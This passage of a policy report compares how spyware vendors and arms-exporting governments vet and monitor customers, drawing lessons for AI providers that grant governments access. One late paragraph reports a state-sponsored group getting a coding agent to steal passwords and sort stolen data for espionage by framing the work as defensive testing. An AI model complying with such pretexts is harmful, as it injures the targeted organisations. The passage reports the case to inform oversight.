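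All four countries score well above the floor of 25, and different weights would hardly change that. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, and the lowest figure for any of the four is Mexico's 30 for corruption. Some of NSO's other sources rated Mexico worse, particularly for political stability, but Mexico would have fallen below 25 only if NSO had given those sources most of the weight.

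Spain, Poland and Hungary would probably have landed in the top band, where the initial rating is low for deals in categories A and B and moderate for those in category C. In the year to April 2021, NSO Group approved about half of its potential deals without extra conditions, and all the deals approved this way were in countries with the lowest risk rankings. The Polish and Hungarian agencies could have been approved the same way. Mexico would have landed in the middle band and might have had to accept extra conditions.

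Raising the minimum score wouldn't have solved the problem. To exclude Poland, NSO would have needed a minimum of about 74 on this rough scale, which would have ruled out most of the world while still admitting Spain.

The hidden weights could decide the result for Saudi Arabia, which averages almost exactly 25. An assessor who gave more weight to political freedom would refuse it, while one who gave more weight to corruption would accept it. NSO sold to Saudi Arabia but paused the contract over the use of Pegasus in connection with the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The Israeli export licence was supposed to be a second check on NSO's judgement, but according to Smalley, Israeli officials then pressed the company to restart the contract.

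A closer look at Hungary's institutions would have revealed more. In January 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, that the country's law on secret surveillance violated the right to privacy, partly because the justice minister, a politician, approved the surveillance instead of a judge. Anyone could have read that judgment before selling Hungary a surveillance tool. It concerned independent approval, a safeguard that NSO's contract calls for, but a court ruling on one statute barely affects an average of national indices.

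Poland shows how much damage one agency can do in a country with a good score. Prosecutors allege that the former government used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's election campaign. He told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the attackers obtained 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television broadcast altered versions to discredit him. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had requested the surveillance. By December 2026 prosecutors had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus.

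Tusk has also alleged that the governing party paid for Pegasus from a fund for victims of crime. If so, a seller could have gotten a warning that no country index could provide by asking which budget the money came from and which parliamentary committee had approved it.

Spain is harder to judge because some of its surveillance may have been lawful, and perhaps even proper. In 2022 the head of its intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that a judge had approved the surveillance of 18 people in the Catalan independence movement. Citizen Lab, which studies digital security at the University of Toronto, had counted more than 60 Catalans whose phones had been targeted or infected with Pegasus. Because of state secrecy, the victims can't find out who ordered the rest of the surveillance, or why.

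Abuses continued after NSO adopted the procedure and raised the minimum score. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) found that someone used Pegasus to hack Stelios Kouloglou, a member of the European Parliament, while he was serving on the committee investigating Pegasus, which started work in 2022. NSO renews its due diligence every year, so it should also have reviewed its Polish customer at least once during the surveillance.

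### Hacking Team had a rule and didn't follow it

NSO would have approved the wrong customers even if everyone at the company had applied its score honestly. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, by contrast, had a published customer policy that would have excluded some of its worst customers, but it sold to them anyway. The evidence is unusually good because a 2015 breach exposed the company's internal files.

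According to the policy, Hacking Team sold only to governments, refused countries that international organisations had blacklisted, and checked prospective customers for credible signs that they would use the software to abuse human rights. An outside panel reviewed proposed sales. The company also promised to stop supporting a customer that misused the software.

In 2012 Hacking Team agreed to sell its software to Sudan's National Intelligence and Security Service for €960,000. The UN had an arms embargo on Darfur at the time, and the EU had one on all of Sudan. When UN investigators asked about Sudan, the company replied in January 2015 that it had no current business there. This was narrowly true, since the leaked files show that it had suspended the account two months earlier. One internal list marked Sudan as "not officially supported". The company also argued that its software wasn't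 a weapon, so the UN embargo didn't cover it.

A simple assessment would have been enough in Sudan's case. Transparency International scored the country 13 out of 100 in 2012, and Sudan's security service was notorious. A minimum score like NSO's would very likely have blocked the sale if the company had respected it.

In February 2014, Citizen Lab published evidence that someone had used Hacking Team's spyware against journalists at ESAT, an Ethiopian broadcaster based abroad. Hacking Team kept its Ethiopian customer. When Citizen Lab reported new attacks on ESAT's journalists in March 2015, the company suspended the account. But its leaked emails, which Human Rights Watch analysed, show that within weeks staff were discussing a new contract with closer supervision. In one exchange, the main complaint was that the Ethiopians had used the software so clumsily that researchers had caught them,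 and whether the journalists were legitimate targets seemed to matter less.

Before the leak, an outsider who read only Hacking Team's policy would have had little reason to rank the company below NSO. The policy included an outside panel, a promise to investigate and a threat to withdraw support. But none of these committed the company to a specific action when it received a specific kind of evidence, so its managers could decide each time that the evidence wasn't enough.

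### Paragon, Italy and the logs

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli company, presented itself as a more ethical vendor and tried to avoid these problems by selling its spyware, Graphite, only to democracies. This rule was much simpler than NSO's matrix and would have excluded both Sudan and Saudi Arabia.

On 31 January 2025, WhatsApp said it had notified about 90 people, including journalists and activists, that someone had targeted them with Paragon's Graphite spyware. Several were in Italy, including Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, who work for a charity that rescues migrants at sea. Within a week, newspapers reported that Paragon had cut off its Italian customers.

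Paragon and the Italian government disagree about how their contracts ended. Paragon said it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato, and that it terminated the contracts because the Italian authorities declined. The government said the two sides had ended the relationship by mutual agreement. Its intelligence department said it had refused the check because it would have given a foreign company access to secret data, and because nobody could have verified the company's methods.

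Italy's reason has some merit, because an intelligence service that let a foreign vendor examine its target lists would alarm its sources and its partners abroad. But a vendor that can't check the logs can't tell whether an accusation is true, so it must either trust the customer or leave. Unlike Hacking Team in 2014, Paragon left.

Copasir, Italy's parliamentary committee on the intelligence services, examined the services' Graphite records. In June 2025 it concluded that they had lawfully monitored Casarini and Caccia, and it found no sign that they had targeted Cancellato. A week later Citizen Lab published forensic evidence that Graphite had infected the phone of Ciro Pellegrino, one of Cancellato's colleagues at the Italian news site Fanpage. Either another Graphite customer was hacking the site's journalists, or the committee had missed something.

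That question was still unsettled in late 2026. Rijtano reports that Casarini, Caccia and a third activist, David Yambio, dispute the justification for the surveillance. Paragon once offered to help establish the facts. But Italian magistrates have been investigating for more than a year, and the company has not answered the requests they sent through Israel, according to Violante (2026), in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana*.

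Italy has courts, a free press and a parliamentary committee with access to the spyware's records. That is far more oversight than most of NSO's rejected applicants could have shown. It led to an inquiry within months, but not to an answer that the targets or the public could check. Paganini (2026), in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*, describes the same pattern across Europe, with governments citing national security while victims spend years in court. Only Greece has convicted anyone. In February 2026 a court there convicted four people linked to Intellexa, the company behind Predator spyware, but suspended their sentences pending appeal. Nobody has identified the officials who ordered the surveillance.

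### The figures disappear

NSO published another transparency report on 7 January 2026. Unlike earlier reports, it left out how many customers NSO had in total and how many it had refused or cut off over abuses, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. NSO instead drew attention to its submission to the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by Britain and France to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools. British and French officials said they hadn't invited NSO, and that submitting something didn't make a company a responsible actor.

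The omission came when outsiders had more reason to ask for the numbers. In February 2025 Amnesty found that someone had used Pegasus against two Serbian journalists, the third time in two years that it had documented such attacks on Serbian civil society. That October an American judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the damages it owed from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

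No law required NSO to publish its refusals, and its critics had used the earlier figures against it. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told The Record that the company offered no evidence of its enforcement work, not even a list of the countries it had withdrawn from. Outsiders could estimate from the first two reports that NSO cut off about one customer in ten over two years, but they cannot make the same estimate for 2024 or 2025.

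## How do vetting decisions go wrong?

Governments that supply weapons and military aid have also approved the wrong recipients, sometimes because their rules were weak and sometimes because they ignored good rules. Their mistakes are easier to study than those of NSO or Hacking Team because auditors, inspectors general and judges can demand the files and publish at least some of what they find.

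### Nobody checks the recipient

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, examined Leahy vetting in *Human Rights* (2013). This vetting starts at US embassies, and since at least 2003 the State Department had instructed each embassy to write down how it vets foreign units. According to GAO, the department's human rights bureau had reviewed these procedures for only 43 of the 159 embassies that vetted anyone in fiscal year 2012. The bureau couldn't readily tell whether the other 116 had written procedures.

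Two of the eight embassies the auditors visited, in Guatemala and Malaysia, had no written procedure when the audit began. Staff in Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the Democratic Republic of the Congo said they had written or updated theirs because the auditors were coming. The old version in the Congo described a process the embassy no longer used. Five of the eight procedures left out the legal duty to help the foreign government bring offenders to justice, although the bureau in Washington had reviewed all eight.

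The State Department agreed with GAO's recommendations to clarify its guidance, make sure every embassy had a procedure, and update its training. But five years later, the bureau was still short of staff. The department's inspector general warned in *Inspection of the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor* (2018) that the shortfalls had increased the risk of lapses in Leahy vetting.

Missing paperwork doesn't prove that anyone trained a torturer. GAO's later work on Egypt is stronger evidence, because the auditors looked up individual people. They randomly sampled 166 names from the rosters of Egyptians who had received American-funded training since fiscal year 2011, searched for each name in the vetting database, and found that some were missing. GAO's *Security Assistance* (2016) doesn't give the share that officials had failed to vet, because the State Department considered the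 figure too sensitive to publish. The department couldn't produce a roster for one account, which had paid for at least 26 courses in Egypt.

The gap for equipment was much larger. The United States allocated about $6.5 billion in security aid to Egypt in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, and 99.5% of it went through an account that Egypt used to buy and maintain systems such as F-16s and tanks. State Department policy encouraged officials to vet the units that received such equipment but didn't require it. Instead, officials wrote in eight funding memos that they knew of no credible information about gross violations by any unit that would get the aid. None of the memos named those units, though two named forces that wouldn't get the aid, such as the Cairo military police, whom officials excluded from about $584 million in September 2013. Officials acknowledged to GAO that they had no required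 process for confirming these statements.

A model provider would repeat this mistake if it approved a whole ministry because it had heard nothing bad about the ministry, without asking which offices would use the accounts.

GAO had already recommended vetting equipment recipients in 2011, and the State Department agreed then and again in 2016. According to GAO, the department added features for equipment vetting to its database in 2017, published guidance that required screening, and launched a revised database in 2019. The fix took six to eight years from the first recommendation. The State and Defense departments reported in 2017 that they could no longer determine what had happened with the trainees who had no vetting record.

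### Officials have the evidence but reach no conclusion

British officials had plenty of information about the air war in Yemen, which a Saudi-led coalition began in March 2015. The Ministry of Defence kept a database of air strikes alleged to have broken the law of war. Britain continued to license arms for Saudi Arabia while it was still bound by the EU's clear-risk test.

The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, challenged the licences in court. It lost in the High Court in 2017 but won in the Court of Appeal in June 2019. The appeal judges found that the government had not decided, or tried to decide, whether the coalition had broken the law in any past incident. They held that this was irrational and therefore unlawful.

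The government argued that it often couldn't judge whether another country's air strike was lawful, because it lacked the pilot's orders and the intelligence behind them. It had relied instead on a broader picture, including Saudi assurances, British training for Saudi forces and the coalition's own investigations. The judges accepted that officials might never settle some incidents, but said they could have assessed many others. Officials also needed those assessments to know whether the broader picture was reliable. If unlawful strikes had continued after the training, the training was presumably not working, but officials who never counted unlawful strikes couldn't tell whether they had continued.

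The court ordered the government to take the decisions again, but didn't declare the sales themselves unlawful. The government promised to grant no new licences in the meantime for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. In September 2019 the trade secretary, Liz Truss, had to apologise to the court because officials had issued licences in breach of that promise.

In July 2020 Truss announced that licensing would resume. Officials had now reviewed the allegations and treated the credible ones as if they were violations. Truss concluded that these were "isolated incidents" because they had happened at different times, in different circumstances and for different reasons. She saw no pattern, and therefore no clear risk. The Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged this decision too, but the High Court dismissed the case in June 2023 after hearing some of the evidence in secret.

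The word "isolated" strongly influenced the result, because the EU's guidance treats isolated breaches much more leniently than a pattern. Looking for a pattern is a reasonable way to test whether Saudi commanders were targeting civilians as a policy, but a poor way to judge how likely another unlawful strike was, because that depends mostly on how often such strikes had happened. An airline that has ten crashes from ten different causes has no pattern in Truss's sense, but it is still dangerous. The government never published the number of possible violations, so outsiders can't judge whether they were rare.

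Providers of hosted models are especially prone to this failure because a provider could log hundreds of suspicious requests from a police agency, close each alert as inconclusive, and never decide what to conclude about the agency.

### One recipient gets a special procedure

Junior officials settle nearly all Leahy cases. Charles Blaha, who used to run the State Department office that oversees the vetting, said it handled 200,000 cases a year and that he never saw one go above his level, according to Truthout, an American news site. Israel is the exception, because in 2020 the department began using a separate committee, the Israel Leahy Vetting Forum, to consider possible violations by Israeli units. The committee is made up of State and Defense officials, and its findings need the deputy secretary of state's approval, according to a Fortune (2024) report on a lawsuit against the department.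 The officials must also reach agreement and consult the Israeli government, according to Truthout.

There was a practical reason to vet some aid differently. Nobody can name its final recipients in advance, so the department has to compile a list of barred units for each country that receives it. Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, includes Israel among these countries, along with Egypt, Jordan and Ukraine. But a former official writes in Just Security that the department has never given Israel a list.

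The requirement for agreement probably matters more than the seniority of the people involved. In ordinary vetting, the human rights bureau and the bureau for the region both review a case. If they can't agree on whether damaging information is credible, the department suspends the case and the candidate misses the training, according to *Improving Implementation of the Department of Defense Leahy Law* (McNerney, Blank and colleagues, 2017). In the Israeli forum, if the participants disagree, nobody bars the unit and the aid continues.

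The number of officials who must agree can greatly change the outcome of vetting. Suppose five officials independently review a unit that has committed a gross violation, and each has an 80% chance of finding the evidence credible. They would stop the aid more than 99.9% of the time if one official is enough, but only 33% of the time if all five must agree. Unanimity does protect innocent units. If each official has a 5% chance of believing a false allegation, the one-official rule would block 23% of innocent units, while unanimity would block almost none. Real officials discuss cases, so the gap would be smaller in practice. A government could defend either rule, but it would be harder to defend applying the more lenient one, unanimity, to only one country.

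Kelemen (2024), in *The U.S. hasn't stopped aid for Israeli troops*, reported for NPR that as of April 2024 the State Department had found some Israeli units responsible for gross violations but had not restricted their aid. Days later the department said there were five such units and that Israel had dealt with the violations by four of them. That August it announced that Israel had also "effectively remediated" the violations by the fifth, the Netzah Yehuda Battalion. Its reasons included that two soldiers had left the army and that recruits were being better screened and trained.

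Just Security's *The State Department’s Wrong Decision to Exempt IDF Unit*, also by the former head of vetting, calls this decision directly contrary to the law. Older State Department guidance partly supports him. As GAO summarised it in 2013, a government had to investigate credibly and make sure the accused faced impartial prosecution or appropriate discipline. Moving an offender out of the unit wasn't enough.

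The department's inspector general examined the process in a classified report. The Office of Senator Van Hollen (2025) dated the report to September 2025 in a letter urging the Secretary of State to carry out its recommendations quickly. Officials described some of its contents to The Washington Post, and Hudson, in *Classified US Report Finds Backlog*, wrote that the inspector general had found "many hundreds" of potential violations by Israeli units in Gaza, which would take the department several years to review. Lawfare, a legal news site, later obtained a State Department report, and McBrien (2026), in *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers*, reported a backlog of more than 12 years in reviewing allegations against Israeli units that receive American aid.

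The State Department says it treats Israel like every other country. A spokesperson told ProPublica that it had taken "extensive steps to implement the Leahy law for all countries", including Israel, and was still reviewing reports of violations. ProPublica had earlier reported that the forum had recommended cutting off several units, and that Secretary of State Antony Blinken had received the recommendations months before. Blaha (2026) argues in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department’s Unlawful “Israel Exception” to the Leahy Law* that the inspector general's findings are further evidence that the department is breaking the law.

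Blaha is a committed critic, and a potential violation is not a proven one. Israel also has military prosecutors and independent courts, which would count in its favour under the EU's criteria. These points support clearing particular units after a review, but they don't justify a review that takes years while the aid continues, because a decision that slow has the same effect as approval. The equivalent at an AI company would be to let any compliance lawyer suspend an ordinary customer, but to require the chief executive's agreement to suspend the largest government customer.

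### Officials see the risk and accept it

Israel flies the F-35, an American fighter whose parts come from companies in several allied countries. Many of the parts go into a shared pool of spares, so a supplier may not know which air force will use a given part. Courts in the Netherlands and Britain have had to decide what a government must do when it supplies that pool and one of the users may be breaking the law of war.

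A warehouse in the Netherlands ships American-owned F-35 parts under a general licence that the Dutch government issued in 2016 with no end date. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the government reassessed the exports to Israel and let them continue. Oxfam Novib and two other Dutch organisations sued. In February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s in serious violations of the law of war, and gave the government seven days to stop the exports to Israel. The judges held that EU rules don't allow a government to weigh such a risk against its economic interests or its relations with allies.

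The government stopped the exports but appealed, arguing that foreign policy was its own responsibility. The Supreme Court partly agreed in October 2025, ruling that the appeal judges should not have made the risk assessment themselves. It gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence, but kept the ban in place in the meantime and said the government could not allow the exports if it found a clear risk.

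In September 2024 the British government itself concluded that there was a clear risk that Israel might use British equipment in serious violations of the law of war, and it suspended about 30 of some 350 export licences. It exempted F-35 parts that go to the shared pool. The defence secretary had advised that withholding them would disrupt the whole international fleet and damage American confidence in Britain and NATO.

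Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, but the High Court dismissed its case in June 2025. The judges thought the real question was whether Britain should withdraw from a multinational defence programme, and they left that decision to ministers, who answer to Parliament. In November 2025, the Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal.

The facts were similar, so most of the difference comes from the rules and from how far judges were willing to go. The EU's criteria bind the Dutch government by law. Since leaving the EU, Britain has had its own criteria, which are government policy, so ministers can depart from them for a good enough reason. A rule that allows such exceptions is weakest where it matters most, with the most valuable partners, because there is nearly always an important reason to make an exception for them.

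However, the British decision was more honest than the earlier one on Saudi Arabia. Ministers wrote down the risk, admitted they were making an exception and gave their reasons, so Parliament and the public could argue about the actual choice. Calling a known risk "isolated" or leaving it "under review" avoids that argument.

A provider could be in the same position if it supplied a model to allied defence ministries through a shared platform, learned that one ministry was misusing the model, and kept the service running because it couldn't cut off that ministry without cutting off the others.

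### An emergency power removes the review

American law normally gives Congress time to object before the government completes a large arms sale, but the Secretary of State can waive this waiting period by certifying an emergency. Mike Pompeo did so in May 2019, citing the threat from Iran, for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan worth about $8.1 billion. Members of Congress had been holding up some of the sales, including precision-guided bombs, because of civilian deaths in Yemen. Both chambers then voted to block the transfers, but President Trump vetoed their resolutions.

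The State Department's inspector general reported in August 2020 that Pompeo had followed the legal procedure in making the certification. The law doesn't define an emergency, and the inspector general didn't judge whether there had been one. But the report also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk that the precision-guided munitions would kill civilians, or done enough to reduce it. The department publicly emphasised the finding that Pompeo had followed the procedure, and officials said the report showed that the department had done nothing wrong.

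Both findings can be true, because an emergency certification removes Congress's review but doesn't prevent the department from doing its own. The department skipped Congress's review when its own was also weak, so nobody had to ask how the bombs would be used.

The inspector general also found that since January 2017 the department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates without notifying Congress. Each was too small to require notification, so the department needed no emergency declaration. Together they were worth an estimated $11.2 billion, more than the emergency package.

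If hackers shut down a country's hospitals, a provider might reasonably give the interior ministry its strongest cyber model overnight, without assessing the ministry first. The provider's mistake would be to leave the access in place after the emergency and never do the assessment.

### The recipient changes after approval

In July 2013 the Egyptian military removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. Soon afterwards security forces broke up protests at two squares in and near Cairo and killed between 600 and 900 people, according to State Department reports that GAO cites. The same army and police had been receiving American training for years. These are the results of Leahy vetting for Egypt in the fiscal years around the coup, each of which ended on 30 September:

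| Fiscal year | Approved | Suspended | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,520 | 205 | 12 | 1,737 |
| 2013 | 1,410 | 108 | 4 | 1,522 |
| 2014 | 856 | 185 | 0 | 1,041 |
| 2015 (first half) | 347 | 5 | 0 | 386 |

The total for 2015 includes 34 cases that officials cancelled for administrative reasons.

The State Department rejected no Egyptian candidates after the coup. Officials said the embassy filtered out problem units and individuals before formally nominating anyone. This is plausible, since the number of candidates fell by about a third. The share of suspended cases also rose, from 7% in 2013 to 18% in 2014. This may mean that vetters had become more careful, but at the time they also used suspensions for cancelled courses and typing errors.

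However, the vetters had little information. GAO found that the embassy had recorded few allegations against Egyptian officials in the vetting database since fiscal year 2011, although the department required it to record them. For equipment, officials wrote in the 2014 and 2015 funding memos that the 2013 violence was still under review.

The American government did respond at a higher level, suspending some aid in October 2013 and then resuming it in March 2015, citing national security. But it never formally decided whether the events of July 2013 were a coup. If it had decided they were, the law would have required it to cut off most aid. Vetters could consider a new allegation against a particular unit, but the process had no step for checking whether the state that controlled every unit had changed.

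The State Department treats a Leahy clearance as good for only one year, though a government can change within that time. A provider that approved an agency once and then gave it each new model automatically might not notice a coup, because the agency's name, logins and signed terms could stay the same.

### Refusing the wrong recipients

Officials and foreign governments have long complained that Leahy vetting also blocks aid to people who have done nothing wrong. McNerney and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested this complaint for the Defense Department. They analysed the vetting database and interviewed officials at a sample of embassies and in Washington.

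Between 2011 and 2015 the State Department rejected only 2,363 of about 824,000 cases, or 0.3%. Even if every rejection had been a mistake, the effect on military aid would have been small. But officials suspended or cancelled about another 9%, and those candidates weren't approved either. In 2015, the first full year in which vetters could mark a case as cancelled, cancellations made up more than 85% of the 18,729 cases they didn't approve. Vetters cancel a case when, for example, a birth date is missing and nobody supplies it before the course starts.

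Most of the people in those cases had presumably done nothing wrong. Many were affected because they served in an army with poor records or shared a name with somebody else. Embassy staff in Africa and the Middle East told McNerney and colleagues that common names produced false matches with damaging information. At one embassy, about a quarter of the data from the partner country needed further investigation. Delays made this worse. In 2015, more than 45% of submissions from Africa reached Washington late, compared with 10% from the western hemisphere.

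Some false refusals happened because vetters accepted bad evidence. In one country, the press repeatedly made false accusations against a unit that already had a one-year approval, and the United States suspended all of the unit's training. In another, allegations excluded large parts of the armed forces until an embassy official spent months checking the claims, found discrepancies, and got the people concerned back into vetting. These accounts come from American officials who wanted the training to go ahead, so they may be too generous to the units.

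In a better-documented case from GAO's Egyptian files, the State Department suspended a trainee in fiscal year 2015 because it couldn't rule out in time that his unit had taken part in torture at a military prison. The embassy later found information that cleared the unit, and the department approved him for a different course the same year. Another Egyptian lost his place over possible links to terrorism. The embassy found no credible information to support the suspicion, but the American military office in Cairo had him dropped so that the other participants wouldn't have to wait.

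Vetting seems to have done limited damage to whole programmes. McNerney and colleagues found no evidence for several officials' claim that it caused too many cancelled events, and at least two American regional commanders who had asked for such evidence found little. Embassies usually replaced a blocked candidate with another. One official kept a list of people the department had already vetted and could send at short notice. There were exceptions, such as an embassy that cancelled 25 training events with one partner. The database doesn't record whether a course took place, so nobody can calculate how much training the United States lost.

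Other false refusals never reach the database. The US military's Africa Command reported that American and partner officials screen candidates first and nominate only those they expect to pass. They leave out abusers, but also units whose accusers have little credibility, because disproving the allegations would take too long. This informal filtering, which may also explain Egypt's lack of rejections, therefore hides mistakes in both directions. Suspensions are also hard for outsiders to see. Human Rights First points out that suspended units don't appear on the public list of barred units, and that the department doesn't have to report them to Congress, even in confidence.

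An old violation can also keep a unit barred from aid long after it has changed. Officials complained to McNerney and colleagues that some units were still barred for abuses committed more than ten years earlier, although everyone who had served in them at the time had left. In 2013, State Department officials told GAO that they knew of no case in which the Secretary of State had restored aid to a barred unit because its government was bringing the offenders to justice. By 2017, Afghanistan, Georgia, Guyana and Mexico had gotten units readmitted after long efforts by American embassies and commanders. Officials elsewhere were reluctant to try, and one regional command that asked its embassies for candidates in 2013 was still waiting for an answer in 2016.

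Foreign officials often didn't know what they were supposed to fix. In four of the eight countries GAO visited, they asked for more information about why the United States had withheld aid and said they would use it to investigate the allegations. Even an honest government can't act on a refusal that nobody explains. A provider would make the same mistake if it turned down a laboratory over an old or mistaken press report without saying why. The laboratory couldn't correct the error or show what it had changed since the report.

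When vetting blocks a candidate for a training course, another qualified officer can usually take the place. Applicants for AI access are harder to replace. If a provider wrongly refuses the only agency that defends a country's hospitals, approving a bank doesn't make up for it, and the agency loses time that attackers can use. False refusals could therefore harm an AI provider's applicants more than they harm most of the armies in the Leahy database, even if they are no more frequent.

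## What happens after access is granted, withdrawn or refused?

A supplier that has approved the wrong recipient can limit the damage only if someone notices what the recipient is doing. Since 1996 American law has required the government to monitor the weapons it supplies and, as far as practicable, to make sure that recipients use them for the agreed purposes. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers licensed sales by American companies. Officials in both programmes learn much more about where a weapon is than about how its owner uses it.

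### What American inspectors check

For ordinary equipment under Golden Sentry, American military staff in the recipient country must look at one item or group of items each quarter, which they can do while visiting a base on other business. For sensitive equipment, such as air-to-air missiles and some night-vision devices, they must inspect the storage site and check every serial number once a year. These checks can catch diversion. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes an official who noticed vehicles whose markings suggested the recipient had passed them to a unit the United States hadn't approved.

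The department decides which weapons get the stricter checks based on the risk of diversion. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) gives three criteria: the loss of a military technology, the loss of encryption equipment, and the danger that terrorists or insurgents will get a weapon that is easy to carry and hide. An official applying these criteria would closely watch shoulder-fired missiles but would have no reason to watch a truck that an interior ministry might use to frighten protesters.

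Under Blue Lantern, officials check whether a foreign buyer exists, whether the deal is genuine and whether the goods are secure. They can do this before granting a licence, before shipment or after delivery. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the State Department's annual report by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that officials began more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025, up from 292 the year before. They closed more than 350 cases, of which 27% were unfavourable, down from more than a third in 2024. Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to pick out applications for possible checks, so these percentages don't apply to American arms exports as a whole.

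| Leading reasons for an unfavourable result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign party refused to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information, or an unreliable foreign party | 27 | 29 |
| Officials couldn't confirm the order or its receipt | 10 | 20 |
| Officials couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

Damaging information could be about human rights abuses, but none of the other reasons relates to how anyone used the goods. The regional figures are also too erratic to be much evidence about conduct. The unfavourable share fell from 40% to 10% in sub-Saharan Africa and rose from 17% to 50% in South and Central Asia, probably because each region had at most a couple of dozen cases.

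### The Jeeps outside the embassy

Between 2013 and 2018, the United States gave Guatemala 220 Jeeps for police and military task forces meant to fight drug trafficking near the border. On 31 August 2018, President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed commission against impunity, which was reportedly investigating his campaign's finances. That day, seven of the Jeeps, with mounted weapons, circled the American embassy and later parked outside the commission's headquarters. A Guatemalan official said they were there to protect justice and security institutions, but American officials saw it as intimidation.

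They almost certainly noticed it, but their departments handled it badly. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) found that officials had looked into at least five allegations about these Jeeps but had at first recorded only one. The Defense Department had supplied the Jeeps under a counter-narcotics law, so Golden Sentry didn't cover them. The State Department concluded that it therefore had no duty to investigate, while the Defense Department said investigating was the State Department's job. Neither opened a formal investigation. Six weeks after the incident at the embassy, the Defense Department signed an agreement to hand over 38 more Jeeps, though it later stopped the transfer. In February 2019 it ended its aid to the task forces, but it had no authority to take back the Jeeps they already had.

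Golden Sentry might not have helped much even if it had covered the Jeeps. Under its written guidance, the programme is supposed to verify that recipients use weapons as agreed, but defence officials told GAO that they hadn't designed it to check how recipients use equipment and relied mainly on third-party reports to find misuse. The defence department has also called monitoring the use of weapons in operations "not feasible", according to a statement by Senators Warren, Sanders and Lee that Vote Smart republished. The department cited the number of weapons, a shortage of staff, the danger to staff and their lack of access to war zones.

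In Yemen the same gap affected far more people. In fiscal years 2015 to 2021, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates got at least $54.6 billion in weapons, training and other support through the Defense Department, and paid for most of it. GAO's *Yemen* (2022) found that, despite several reports of extensive civilian harm from the two countries' attacks, the Defense Department had reported no incidents of possible unauthorised use and the State Department couldn't show that it had investigated any. The Associated Press (2022) reported that officials at Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, didn't know how staff in the two countries could find out whether American weapons had hit anything other than legitimate targets. The State Department replied that it had documented its oversight, but the documents didn't change GAO's conclusion. An inspector can work out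 how many bombs are gone by counting those left in a depot, but needs the air force's target records or witnesses on the ground to learn what the bombs hit.

In August 2023 the State Department adopted a procedure for handling reports of civilian harm. Officials first establish whether an American weapon was involved, then consider what the incident means for policy and choose a response. GAO accepted that the procedure met its recommendation, but its matching recommendation to the Defense Department was still open in 2026.

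Discovering a violation doesn't help if nobody follows it up. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations of arms agreements, and for 76 of them its records contained nothing about the status or findings of the State Department's investigation. One case, in which an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, was recorded as closed two years later, although the State Department official responsible for it told GAO that he hadn't investigated. GAO also examined 12 selected incidents closely and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new sales to the countries involved while the incidents were under investigation. If nobody records the findings, embassy staff assessing the next sale may not know there was a problem. A model provider would have the same trouble if its misuse investigators didn't share their conclusions with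 the people who renew contracts.

### What a hosted model lets its provider see

The provider of a hosted model can keep a log of what the customer asked and what the model answered, the kind of record that Central Command lacked. It can run classifiers, automated filters that look for signs of misuse and block the answer or flag the account. It can set rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given period, so that a team approved to test one network can't quietly scan a thousand. It can also suspend a single user, an office or the customer's whole organization.

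| | Weapon | Hosted model | Model on the customer's own network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has it? | Inventories, if the customer admits inspectors | Account records, though staff can share a login | The customer's word, or an inspection |
| What is it used for? | Mostly reports from outsiders | Logs and classifiers, if the contract allows them | The customer's logs, if it shares them |
| How can the supplier stop it? | By withholding spare parts and future sales | By suspending the account | By withholding updates and newer models |

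In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. Arms exporters can rarely observe a customer's operation in such detail. But a few of the intrusions had succeeded, and the group had got the agent to cooperate by describing the work as defensive security testing.

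That deception is harder to detect at an approved institution. The spies were using a commercial product, and many of their requests would have been unusual for an ordinary customer. A penetration-testing team with trusted access is expected to send such requests routinely. Its logs look much the same whether or not the owner of the target network has agreed to the test, so the provider also needs outside information, such as a list of the systems the team may attack.

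### Where the logs run out

A provider loses most of these advantages when the customer runs the model. In a statement about its work for Israel's defence ministry, Microsoft (2025) said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. It couldn't see into the ministry's government cloud either, because other companies supplied it. The provider of a model on a classified network, like the one OpenAI supplied to the American nuclear weapons laboratories, is presumably in much the same position.

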